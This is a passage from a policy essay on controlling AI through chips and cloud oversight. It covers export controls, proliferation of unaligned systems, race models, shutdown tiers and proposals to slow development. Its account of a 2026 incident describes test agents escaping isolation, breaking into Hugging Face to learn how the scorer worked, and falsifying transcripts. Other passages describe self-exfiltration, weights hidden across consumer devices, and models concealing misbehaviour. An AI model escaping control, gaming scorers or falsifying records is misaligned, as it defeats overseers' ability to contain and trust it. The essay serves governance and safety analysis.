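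Chip controls can still slow this kind of spread indirectly. Few organisations can train a strong open-weight model, and everyone who relies on their releases has to wait for them. A government that delays those organisations by six months might delay thousands of downstream users by just as long, without checking any of them. But this works only while no unrestricted developer releases an equally good model, and American companies, Meta in particular, pioneered open-weight releases.

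*Distillation* avoids much of the cost of training. A developer puts many questions to a more capable model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each weight and each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. To train an existing model with 30 billion weights on a billion tokens of answers would thus take about 2 × 10^20 operations:

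6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^20

At the speed assumed above, that would take a single H100 about five days, though in practice the developer would use several chips to have enough memory. The developer needs a decent model to start from, and the copy is usually weaker than the original on subjects that the questions didn't cover. Distillation is therefore more useful for catching up than for advancing the frontier. The stronger model's owner can block suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning, but limiting chips hardly affects a method that needs so few.

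Stealing model weights is another way around the controls. The Diffusion Rule set security standards for storing the weights of advanced closed models abroad, but the administration dropped those standards with the rest of the rule.

Better algorithms make the 750-chip limit less effective over time, as they do any fixed threshold. A cluster of 20,000 H100s has about 27 times the computing power of 750. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, 750 chips will be able to do three years from now what 20,000 can do today. If it improves tenfold a year, that will take about 17 months.

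### Restricting the model instead

In June 2026 the US government tried a much more direct control. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, from its Mythos and Fable lines, to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

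The Commerce Department partly lifted the shutdown that same month by authorising release to specific trusted partners, according to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The directive did not lead to a standing control on models, and in November BIS scrapped the Diffusion Rule's export category for weights.

Chip controls take months or years to affect which models exist, whereas the directive cut off access to two finished models almost at once. It also prevented foreign customers from distilling those models, because they could no longer collect the models' answers. But it couldn't stop developers in other countries from releasing their own models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, about a month after the directive, and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July.

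The directive also took a defensive tool away from allies. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that dependent countries should negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. If governments follow that advice, blunt controls on closed models will increase demand for open-weight models, which are the hardest to control.

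### Did the controls delay anyone?

The current gap between Chinese developers and the leading ones doesn't show what the gap would have been without the controls. Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese developers are still behind, and critics can answer that they are only months behind.

If compute shortages caused the whole four-month lag of open-weight models, then by the delay formula their developers were short of compute by a factor of only 1.4 (if algorithmic efficiency triples every year) or 2.2 (if it improves tenfold). A tenfold cut in compute should have produced a much longer lag. The real cut may have been small, because Chinese companies kept buying permitted chips and renting better ones abroad, or it may have been large but offset by published methods and distillation. The lag alone isn't enough to tell which.

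The four-month lag could overstate or understate the controls' effect. Part of it would probably exist anyway, because catching up with a leader usually takes time. But with unlimited chips, Chinese developers might have drawn level or taken the lead. If they would have taken the lead, the controls set them back by more than four months.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points to Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, two strong models that Chinese companies trained on chips the export rules allowed. Those chips were good enough to produce competitive results, though better ones might still have helped the companies.

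Indirect evidence suggests that the restricted chips matter. Chinese companies rented them in other countries, and when the US government moved to stop this, China's foreign ministry accused it of economic coercion and promised countermeasures. But a company may want better chips mainly to serve more customers or cut its costs, so this evidence doesn't show how much the controls delay its next model.

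The evidence fits a delay of some months for the developers that the controls target, but it doesn't rule out almost no delay or one of more than a year. Better evidence may be slow to come. The United States loosened its controls on China in January 2026 and tightened them in November, so if the lag changes in 2027, researchers will struggle to tell which decision caused it.

### The case against controlling compute

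Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to control. Gupta and Reddie use the term "LLM (large language model) Mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it. Their counterexamples are small military systems that no limit on large clusters would prevent. Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of weights, on processors about 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese dataset called *Zhousidun* is for training software to pick out radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers.

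These examples are persuasive about weapons, but less so about the spread of general-purpose models. A program that recognises radars can't also plan a cyberattack or explain laboratory methods to a novice, and the models that are best at such varied tasks have so far needed a lot of compute. Someone who accepts the Ukrainian example can therefore still favour chip controls as a way to slow the spread of those models.

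Gupta and Reddie's political argument is harder to answer. They contend that the US government never defined the harm it was trying to prevent, so officials had no test to apply when industry asked for looser rules. The Commerce Department's explanation for dropping the Diffusion Rule supports them, since it cited the burden on companies and the damage to diplomacy but did not argue that the risks of misuse had fallen. They propose defining the "weaponisation" of AI by intent and demonstrated capability, and basing controls on regularly updated tests of what systems can do. Such tests would measure danger more directly than chip counts. However, evaluators can only test a model that already exists, and if its developer has published the weights, a worrying result comes too late to stop the model from spreading.

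AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against comparing AI to nuclear weapons for three reasons. First, AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Second, governments cannot withhold any AI input as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers have moved advanced chips to China and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. Third, AI's strategic value is a matter of degree, because an outdated model is just less useful than a new one, while even an old and crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

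The first two points count against any plan to restrict access to AI permanently. They are weaker against a plan to delay its spread, and the essay accepts that export controls can delay competitors for a time. The third point could even support delay. If the value of AI in a conflict depends on having better models than the other side, a lag of a few months has some value, while delaying a country's first nuclear bomb by a few months changes little in the long run. This reasoning doesn't apply to a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, because an outdated model may be enough.

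The essay recommends that governments instead work through standards bodies and sector regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies can set rules for hospitals and airlines that use AI openly, but they have much less influence over someone who downloads a model to break into a hospital's network.

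## Why is the spread of unaligned systems a separate danger?

An unaligned system could do as much damage as someone who downloads a model to break into a hospital's network, even if nobody intended any harm. Its developer might want to sell a useful product and its customers might pass every background check, but the system might still pursue an aim that no one meant to give it.

This is possible because developers do not write a model's aims into it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that an automated process sets the model's weights, and nobody can predict with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. Testing may not settle this either. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, warns that training a system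 not to misbehave may instead teach it to hide its misbehaviour until people can no longer stop it. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly.

The risk of misuse and the risk of losing control of AI can change independently. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a future in which the US government races to build advanced AI and keeps it from everyone else. They judge the risk of misuse there to be low and the risk of losing control to be high. Both researchers favour an international halt, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that preference, because guarding a system from thieves doesn't correct its aims. A system that reliably obeys its users also obeys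 malicious ones, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that one risk could even rise as the other falls, since learning that AI systems are unlikely to take over might make catastrophic misuse more likely.

### How unaligned systems could multiply

An unaligned system can turn up in more places by three routes:

- Another developer trains one. Each new developer makes its own choices about data, methods and testing, and so has its own chance of getting them wrong.
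- Someone copies or releases one that already exists, by stealing the weights or publishing them.
- The system obtains compute for itself, for instance by renting machines or breaking into them, and runs there without anyone's permission.

Copying a flawed model makes the mistake harder to undo, because the developer can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. Copying doesn't add another chance of making the mistake, as training a new model would, because every copy has the same flaw. But some people may retrain their copies, which could introduce new flaws.

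### What each extra developer adds

Suppose that each developer has a probability *p* of losing control of an advanced system over some period, and that one such loss is enough to cause a disaster for everyone. If the developers' chances are independent, all *n* of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one disaster is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 2%, the total is about 10% with five developers and about 33% with twenty. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure.

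Independence is a strong assumption. Frontier developers train similar models in similar ways, so a flaw in the common method could affect all of them. In the extreme case, the method fails for all of them or for none, so the total risk stays at 2% however many developers use it.

Developers' risks may be partly shared. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their common method is unsound. If it is unsound, each developer has a 20% chance of losing control, depending on its own precautions and luck. If it is sound, none of them loses control. Each developer's risk is still 2%, but the chance that at least one loses control can never exceed 10%, however many developers there are.

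| Number of developers | Independent chances | Partly shared flaw | Fully shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% | 2% |

The case for preventing new developers from entering the field is much weaker in the last column than in the first. However, the evidence for shared flaws comes from how developers work, not from measurements of how often their systems fail together. A fully shared flaw would also cause a worse disaster. If only one developer in twenty loses control, the other nineteen may have reliable systems that can help contain the damage, but no developer would have one if all twenty lost control at once.

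Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose four careful developers each have a 0.5% chance of losing control, and a careless one has an 8% chance. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 9.8%. If the careful four halved their own risks at great expense, the total would still be 8.9%, and if they stopped work altogether, it would be 8%. If only the careless one stopped, it would fall to 2%. Scher and colleagues make the same point about countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

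Karnofsky compares the developers' situation to a race through a minefield in which one mine can endanger all the runners. If a cautious developer moves too fast, it may set off a mine itself, but if it moves too slowly, a less cautious rival may get ahead and set one off. He hopes that cautious developers and governments will together be strong enough at any given time to contain the incautious ones, by stopping them from using unaligned systems or limiting the damage if they do. This may require cautious actors to have powerful AI of their own, so he doesn't advise them simply to abstain from building it.

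### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers who all want to avoid harm would take too many risks if each relied on its own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates whether the action will do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. If the action is harmful, any members who go ahead will be those who most underestimated the harm, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a member.

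One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done it. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but the species went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

The calculation is similar to the one for many developers, but *p* is now the probability that one member wrongly judges a harmful action to be good. Bostrom and colleagues give the action a true value of −1 and assume that each person's error in estimating this value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person misjudges the action about 16% of the time. With four people, the probability that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%.

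For AI developers, the action might be training a more capable system or publishing its weights, and each developer's estimate would come from its own safety tests. If they all used the same tests, they would tend to make the same errors, and adding developers would make less difference.

The curse is avoidable in principle. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that it does not afflict every group of agents, because people who know they are fallible can allow for it. In another example, Bostrom and colleagues consider an action that is as likely to be good as bad. They calculate that two people should each act only if they estimate its value at more than 0.54, and that for four people the threshold should be 1. A developer would therefore have to trust its own safety tests less with every new competitor, even though competition gives it a reason to trust them.

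Groups can also agree to decide together. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the moratorium held until a conference the following year settled on safety guidelines.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action by citing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues in the original paper that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have had too little unilateral action because of strong pressures to conform, in which case the curse did some good. The strength of this defense depends on whether society can survive the failures and learn from them. Society could do so with many of the dissidents' mistakes, but the loss of control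 that Scher and colleagues fear would be permanent.

### Racing and the cost of safety

Developers also have selfish reasons to take risks, because the winner of a race keeps most of the reward while everyone shares the harm from a disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists competition among developers as a separate risk because it makes unsafe releases more likely.

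*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first advanced AI. Each of *n* teams has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. The teams' *enmity*, *e*, is how much they mind losing to each other. When *e* is 0, they don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

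Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, and so:

s = μ/(en)

For n teams with a level of enmity e between them, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en. When μ and e are both 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams but only to 60% for five.

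Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so extra teams raise the risk only by making the winner less careful. The calculation for many developers instead kept each developer's risk fixed, and the total rose because each developer added another chance of disaster. If both effects operate, the risk rises faster than in either calculation.

The result that more teams mean more risk has an exception. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only the weaker teams take large risks, because the stronger ones expect to win anyway. With *μ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five still raises the risk, from 56% to 72%. But if *μ* is 6, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the risk falls from 2.1% to 0.5%, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

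Information can also increase the risk in this model. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn their own capabilities.

Real developers may not behave like this. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argued that the race is not a coordination failure. His interviewer, Wiblin, said Karnofsky strongly rejects the idea that everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If Karnofsky is right, removing competitors would increase the leaders' caution less than the model suggests.

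How much developers cut corners also depends on the *safety tax*, the extra cost of building and using an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. This might include the chips a developer uses for testing, or the sales it loses by releasing later. Karnofsky finds the situation worrying even if a safe system takes only 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because so many developers might decline to make that effort.

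### Objections to limiting the number of developers

One objection is that the leaders' own systems may be the most dangerous. Pilz and colleagues include evading human control among the capabilities that large developers are likely to reach first. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of losing control and four followers have a 2% chance each. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the five loses control is about 17%. Shutting out all four followers would lower that to 10%. Supporters of limits can reply that the leader's success in keeping control wouldn't protect anyone from a follower that repeated the work less carefully. That justifies some effort to reduce the seven percentage points that the followers add, but it doesn't reduce the larger risk from the leader.

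Having fewer developers might also mean less scrutiny. This matters most if developers share a flawed method, because one outsider who finds the flaw can warn them all. Pilz and colleagues accept that publishing weights lets independent researchers examine a model, although they think it greatly increases the risk of misuse. They point to structured access as a compromise, in which the developer keeps the weights but lets outsiders study the model under controlled conditions. Researchers could then examine a frontier model without training one. This compromise is weaker if the developer can turn away its critics, so someone else would have to set the terms of access.

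The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can yet certify which systems are aligned. Scher and colleagues say that nobody, including regulators and any future standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A government that wanted to stop only unaligned systems from spreading would have no reliable way to recognise them. It could check things that are easier to observe, such as whether a developer protects its weights and lets outsiders test its models, but a developer could do both and still produce an unaligned system.

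Supporters of restriction can answer that uncertainty is a reason to hold back all sufficiently capable systems until better tests exist. That position is coherent, but it no longer singles out unaligned systems. It also applies to the leaders as much as to anyone else, which is why Scher and colleagues argue for international limits on training.

### What chip control could do

Chip controls are most useful for preventing new developers from training their own systems, because training a frontier model takes far more chips than running a copy. If controls kept the number of frontier developers at five instead of letting it grow to twenty, the total risk in the first column of the table would be 10% instead of 33%. If a flaw in one developer's system were always present in the others, limiting the number of developers would not change the total risk.

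Even the larger benefit would shrink as algorithmic efficiency improves, and controls on chips can't easily stop the research behind that improvement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer without a big cluster would find it harder to tell which were worth using.

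A more basic difficulty is that chip controls select developers by resources rather than caution. An official can count the chips in an order and find out who owns the buyer, but can't tell from either how carefully the buyer will train its models. A rich, careless company may get a licence while a careful university can't afford the chips. In the earlier example, with four careful developers and a careless one, excluding two of the careful developers would lower the total risk only from 9.8% to 8.9%, while excluding the careless one would lower it to 2%.

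Large, wealthy companies might be more cautious, since they can pay for safety teams and have reputations to protect. But the need to buy many chips may also select for less cautious companies. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people are unable to take a risky action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never prepared for it. By the same reasoning, the companies that have bought enough chips to train a frontier model are those that thought training one was worthwhile.

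Officials might try to correct for this by favouring developers that seem more careful, for example by subsidising their computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled such policies, with developers dividing their compute between performance and safety. They found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can devote much of its compute to safety. This assumes that the developer values winning rather than performance for its own sake. A moderate subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful often makes things worse, because its rivals neglect safety to stay competitive and the careful developer may not be able to make up the difference. In some cases it is better to subsidise the developer that fears a disaster less, because that developer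 is the most likely to neglect safety under competitive pressure, and the subsidy reduces that pressure.

The model also covers a simpler policy, which is to make compute more expensive for everyone. Let *α* measure how fast safety improves with the compute spent on it, *β* how fast performance improves, and *θ* how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If every developer halves both kinds of spending, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of:

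(1/2)^(α − θβ)

Higher prices therefore improve safety only if θ is greater than α/β. For a developer with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and with α and β both at 0.5, halving compute reduces the risk to about 1.7% if θ is 1.5. If θ is 0.5, the same cut increases the risk to about 2.4%, because doing less safety work adds more risk than building a weaker system removes.

These results come from numerical tests of many combinations of values, not from proofs, and Jensen and colleagues leave out other inputs, such as skilled researchers. No one has a reliable value of *θ* for advanced AI either. Officials therefore can't be sure that rationing chips will make developers more careful.

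Chip records could still help officials decide whom to question. Karnofsky suggests that governments watch for AI projects that use huge amounts of compute but have volunteered no information about their safety practices. Before such a project begins its next large training run, officials could ask how it tests its models and who can shut them down.

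## Can control of hardware contain an unaligned system that already exists?

An AI system that has escaped its developer's control still needs computers to run on. Those computers sit in buildings, use electricity and belong to people who can switch them off. To contain the system through hardware, people would have to find the computers it is using, shut them down and keep it from getting others.

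### What an escaped system needs

Suppose that each copy of an unaligned system takes eight AI chips. With 1,000 chips it can run 125 copies, and it needs another 1,000 to double that number. The number of copies limits how much the system can do at once, for example how many computer networks it can attack. The system might rent machines, break into them, or persuade someone to host it.

Training a model takes far more chips than running a copy because training has to process so much text in a limited time. A developer may train a model on ten trillion tokens, using thousands of chips in parallel to finish within months. A finished copy only has to produce tokens fast enough for its job. At 50 tokens a second, it would take more than 6,000 years to produce ten trillion. A cluster of 20,000 chips, enough to train a very capable model, could run 2,500 copies at eight chips each.

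Containing an existing system is harder than preventing training, because limits on large clusters don't affect a copy that needs only eight chips. At the power use per chip of Amazon's H100 cluster, eight chips draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower.

Hardware still limits how fast the system can grow. If each copy finds chips for one more copy every three days and nobody intervenes, a single copy becomes 128 in three weeks. If providers shut copies down after two days on average, each starts fewer than one new copy on average, and the copies eventually die out. If shutdown takes six days, each copy starts two more and the number keeps growing. Providers therefore have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't have to find every copy at once.

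The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on the skills that self-replication would require. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. These results don't show whether a model would try to copy itself, or how long a copy would survive on the machines of a provider that was looking for it.

### What cloud companies could do

An escaped system would probably run on rented or stolen computing power, so the companies that rent out chips are well placed to find it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these companies secure the models they host against theft, record how much compute each customer uses, check customers' identities and activities, and cut off those who break the rules. They give the example of disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Governments already give similar duties to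 airlines, which verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and to banks, which keep records and block illicit transfers.

Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could probably use the billing and technical data they already hold to tell a training run from inference. Learning finer details, such as what data a customer is training on, would require access to the customer's code and data.

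A provider that rents out chips would struggle to find an escaped system, because a rogue copy running on eight chips would look much like any other customer's chatbot. The provider would have to rely on circumstantial signs, such as a new account that keeps renting more chips, or dozens of accounts that behave identically. Some fast-growing start-ups would show the same signs, so someone would have to investigate before cutting off service.

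Identity checks help if the system has to open its own account, but not if it takes over the account of a customer who has already passed them. The ownership checks under the November 2026 export rule are meant to catch Chinese companies, not software that nobody controls.

### Who could order a shutdown, and how fast

A cloud company can usually suspend a single account under its own terms of service. Larger shutdowns need more authority. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the possible responses into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt:

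| Class | What people would switch off | Who would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Particular systems, up to a single data centre | The developer or the data centre's operator |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud regions or parts of the network | National authorities with emergency powers, in cooperation with other countries |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure, including electricity | The highest political leaders |

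Gruetzemacher also recommends different responses to accidents and deliberate resistance. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices crash. If a circuit breaker fails, the systems should disconnect by default. Against a system actively evading control, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each staying in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

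The best time to act against a capable system is soon after it escapes, while it still depends on a few machines that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this the self-exfiltration window and warns that some incidents may unfold faster than people can make decisions. This is a reason to authorise operators in advance to carry out at least the smallest shutdowns.

Governments may also struggle to identify who or what is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Identifying the attacker was a key need because the international response depended on it. Officials who suspect a foreign government will not start by looking for the chips that rogue agents are running on.

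### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents got out of their developer's control, although they didn't have to find their own chips. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they exploited a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

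METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

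The investigators left much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so the following account of the response relies on the company's own report.

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of the software service, so they took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and stopped the test. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models and secured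 the weights, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

Most forms of hardware oversight would probably have changed little. A chip registry would have listed the chips under their rightful user, and OpenAI would have passed any customer check. Usage records would have shown an AI company testing its own models. OpenAI could also have turned the agents off at any time, and doing so worked when it did, twelve days after they first accessed the internet.

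A government could require large operators, as a condition of getting chips, to halt a test automatically when agents break out of their assigned environment, and to restart it only after an outside reviewer agrees. Such a rule might have kept the test closed for longer than two days after the discovery of 5 July. But a reviewer might have missed the danger too, since OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' message board was.

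The incident also shows that a cloud company could check its customer's identity and still host an unaligned system's code. The agents broke into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform.

Operators also need records they can trust. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. If METR is right, investigators also need records that agents can't reach, such as power use or network traffic measured outside the machines the agents work on.

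*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Axios points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so switching off one machine would not stop them. Even so, OpenAI had an easier job than most responders to an escaped system would have, because it controlled the computing power the models were running on. If the agents had copied the weights to other companies' machines, OpenAI would have needed those companies' help.

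### When copies have spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the worst case, in which a dangerous system has spread around the world and the United States has to act quickly and alone. The paper, also from RAND, leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, although Vermeer thinks they are probably essential to an overall strategy. He examines three global options:

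- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
- The United States could try to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations run the main servers that translate website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable system could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as undersea cables, satellites and private links.
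- Specialised AI tools could hunt the system down or spread alongside it and use up the computing power it needs. These tools are speculative, and people might lose control of them as well.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable and that preventing the situation is far more important. Gruetzemacher is somewhat more hopeful about partial measures, because an incomplete network shutdown can still disrupt the system. But he expects copies would probably keep spreading.

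Some systems may not need a data centre. A model with eight billion weights, at one byte each, fits in 8 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. It would be much less capable than a frontier model, but a large number of copies on home computers would be very hard to remove. Gruetzemacher describes another possibility, in which a large model hides pieces of its weights on thousands of consumer devices. A small program could monitor the news and reassemble the model once the authorities relaxed their controls. The model might run extremely slowly on those devices, so denying it AI chips would still limit what it could do. But its weights can be stored without AI chips, so the system could start again if a shutdown ended too early.

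Other countries may also refuse to help. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight of cloud companies will push AI activity towards places with weaker rules unless many countries adopt it. An escaped system could move there for the same reason, or because the machines are easier to break into. The United States could threaten to stop selling chips to a country that shelters one, but the chips already there would keep working. Gruetzemacher notes that responders would then need that country's cooperation or have to violate its sovereignty.

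A shutdown is much more expensive when nobody knows which machines the system is using, because it has to cover whole data centres, which may also serve hospitals and banks. Suppose an escaped system would do $100 billion of damage and a shutdown would certainly stop it. Switching off eight chips at a cost of $1,000 is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is genuine is at least one in 100 million. Shutting down a whole cloud region at a cost of $1 billion is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 1%, or higher if some copies might survive elsewhere.

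Gruetzemacher argues that governments can reduce these harms in advance by making food supplies, medicine supply chains and power grids better able to withstand a shutdown. Leaders would then be more willing to order one when needed. He considers such preparation more politically feasible than slowing AI development.

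## Should physical-input oversight slow the frontier itself?

Preparing power grids and food supplies for a shutdown, writing new laws, and finding better ways to align AI all take years. Some researchers and company leaders think frontier developers are moving too fast for this work to keep up. They want governments to slow every developer, including the careful ones, and some want a complete halt.

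### Four things that lag behind

Alignment research lags behind AI capabilities. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick models into producing what their developers tried to prevent, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Developers haven't solved these problems, and much harder ones may appear once a model is so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

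Security also lags, and if a developer can't protect its weights, whoever steals them gets each advance. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This suggests that AI companies can be badly exposed, but also that they can improve their security when they spend time on it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks. Evidence of disruption was still thin in June 2026, when the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) noted that US unemployment was only 4.3% and that the last three job reports showed strong growth. Those figures are evidence against claims that AI has already destroyed jobs on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence about the future.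 Legislatures and labour markets adapt slowly, and a government that waits for the figures to worsen will have less time to respond.

Finally, AI may soon speed up its own development. If AI systems did most of the research, each generation could help build the next one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. These AI systems would need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, so limiting chips would slow their research.

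These arguments support different policies, with different conditions for ending them:

| What lags | What it calls for | When the restriction could end |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | A halt, if the remaining work is very large; slower progress, if safety work can keep pace | A halt could end once developers can safely build AI far smarter than people, perhaps after decades. Slower progress has no single end date. |
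| Security | Delaying any model that its developer cannot protect | When the developer can keep out the thieves it expects |
| Institutions | Slower progress for a limited time | When particular laws and defences are in place |
| Human control of AI research | A waiting period before each new model helps build its successor, or a halt before AI can automate the work | When evaluators are satisfied with the new model, or when alignment is solved |

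Only the alignment argument, alone or combined with the self-improvement argument, supports a long halt for everyone. Under the security argument, a developer could continue as soon as it met the security standard.

### Holding back new chips

Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to slow the whole field through the supply of chips. One is a production quota. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, fabs will make another 10 million this year, and a quota holds output at that level when it would otherwise double every year. After three years, the world has 40 million chips instead of 80 million. Without the quota, it would have reached 40 million a year earlier. After five years, it has 60 million instead of 320 million and is two and a half years behind.

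The other is a compute reserve. In Sastry and colleagues' example, suppliers fill half of chip orders immediately and hold the rest for six months. If orders double every year, the orders of six months ago were about 71% as large as today's. Buyers therefore receive half of today's orders plus half of those from six months ago, or about 85% of what they would get without the reserve. This puts supply about three months behind, and the delay doesn't grow.

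Three months is very little, so a reserve is more useful as a brake that officials can apply quickly. If safety tests produced an alarming result, officials could stop releasing the stored chips, immediately cutting deliveries from 85% of orders to 50%. The stored chips would also be a compute overhang, meaning that releasing them all at once could cause a sudden jump in capability.

Neither method requires anyone to know what buyers do with their chips, and officials would only have to watch a few fabs. But a hospital would wait as long for new chips as a frontier developer would, and the chips already in data centres would keep working. A developer could keep training as much as before during the shortage by serving fewer customers.

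### A ban on large training runs

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose to restrict training directly, through an international agreement that works as follows:

1. The United States and China lead a coalition, and are the first members of the council that governs it. Other countries join, attracted by access to AI infrastructure or pressed by sanctions.
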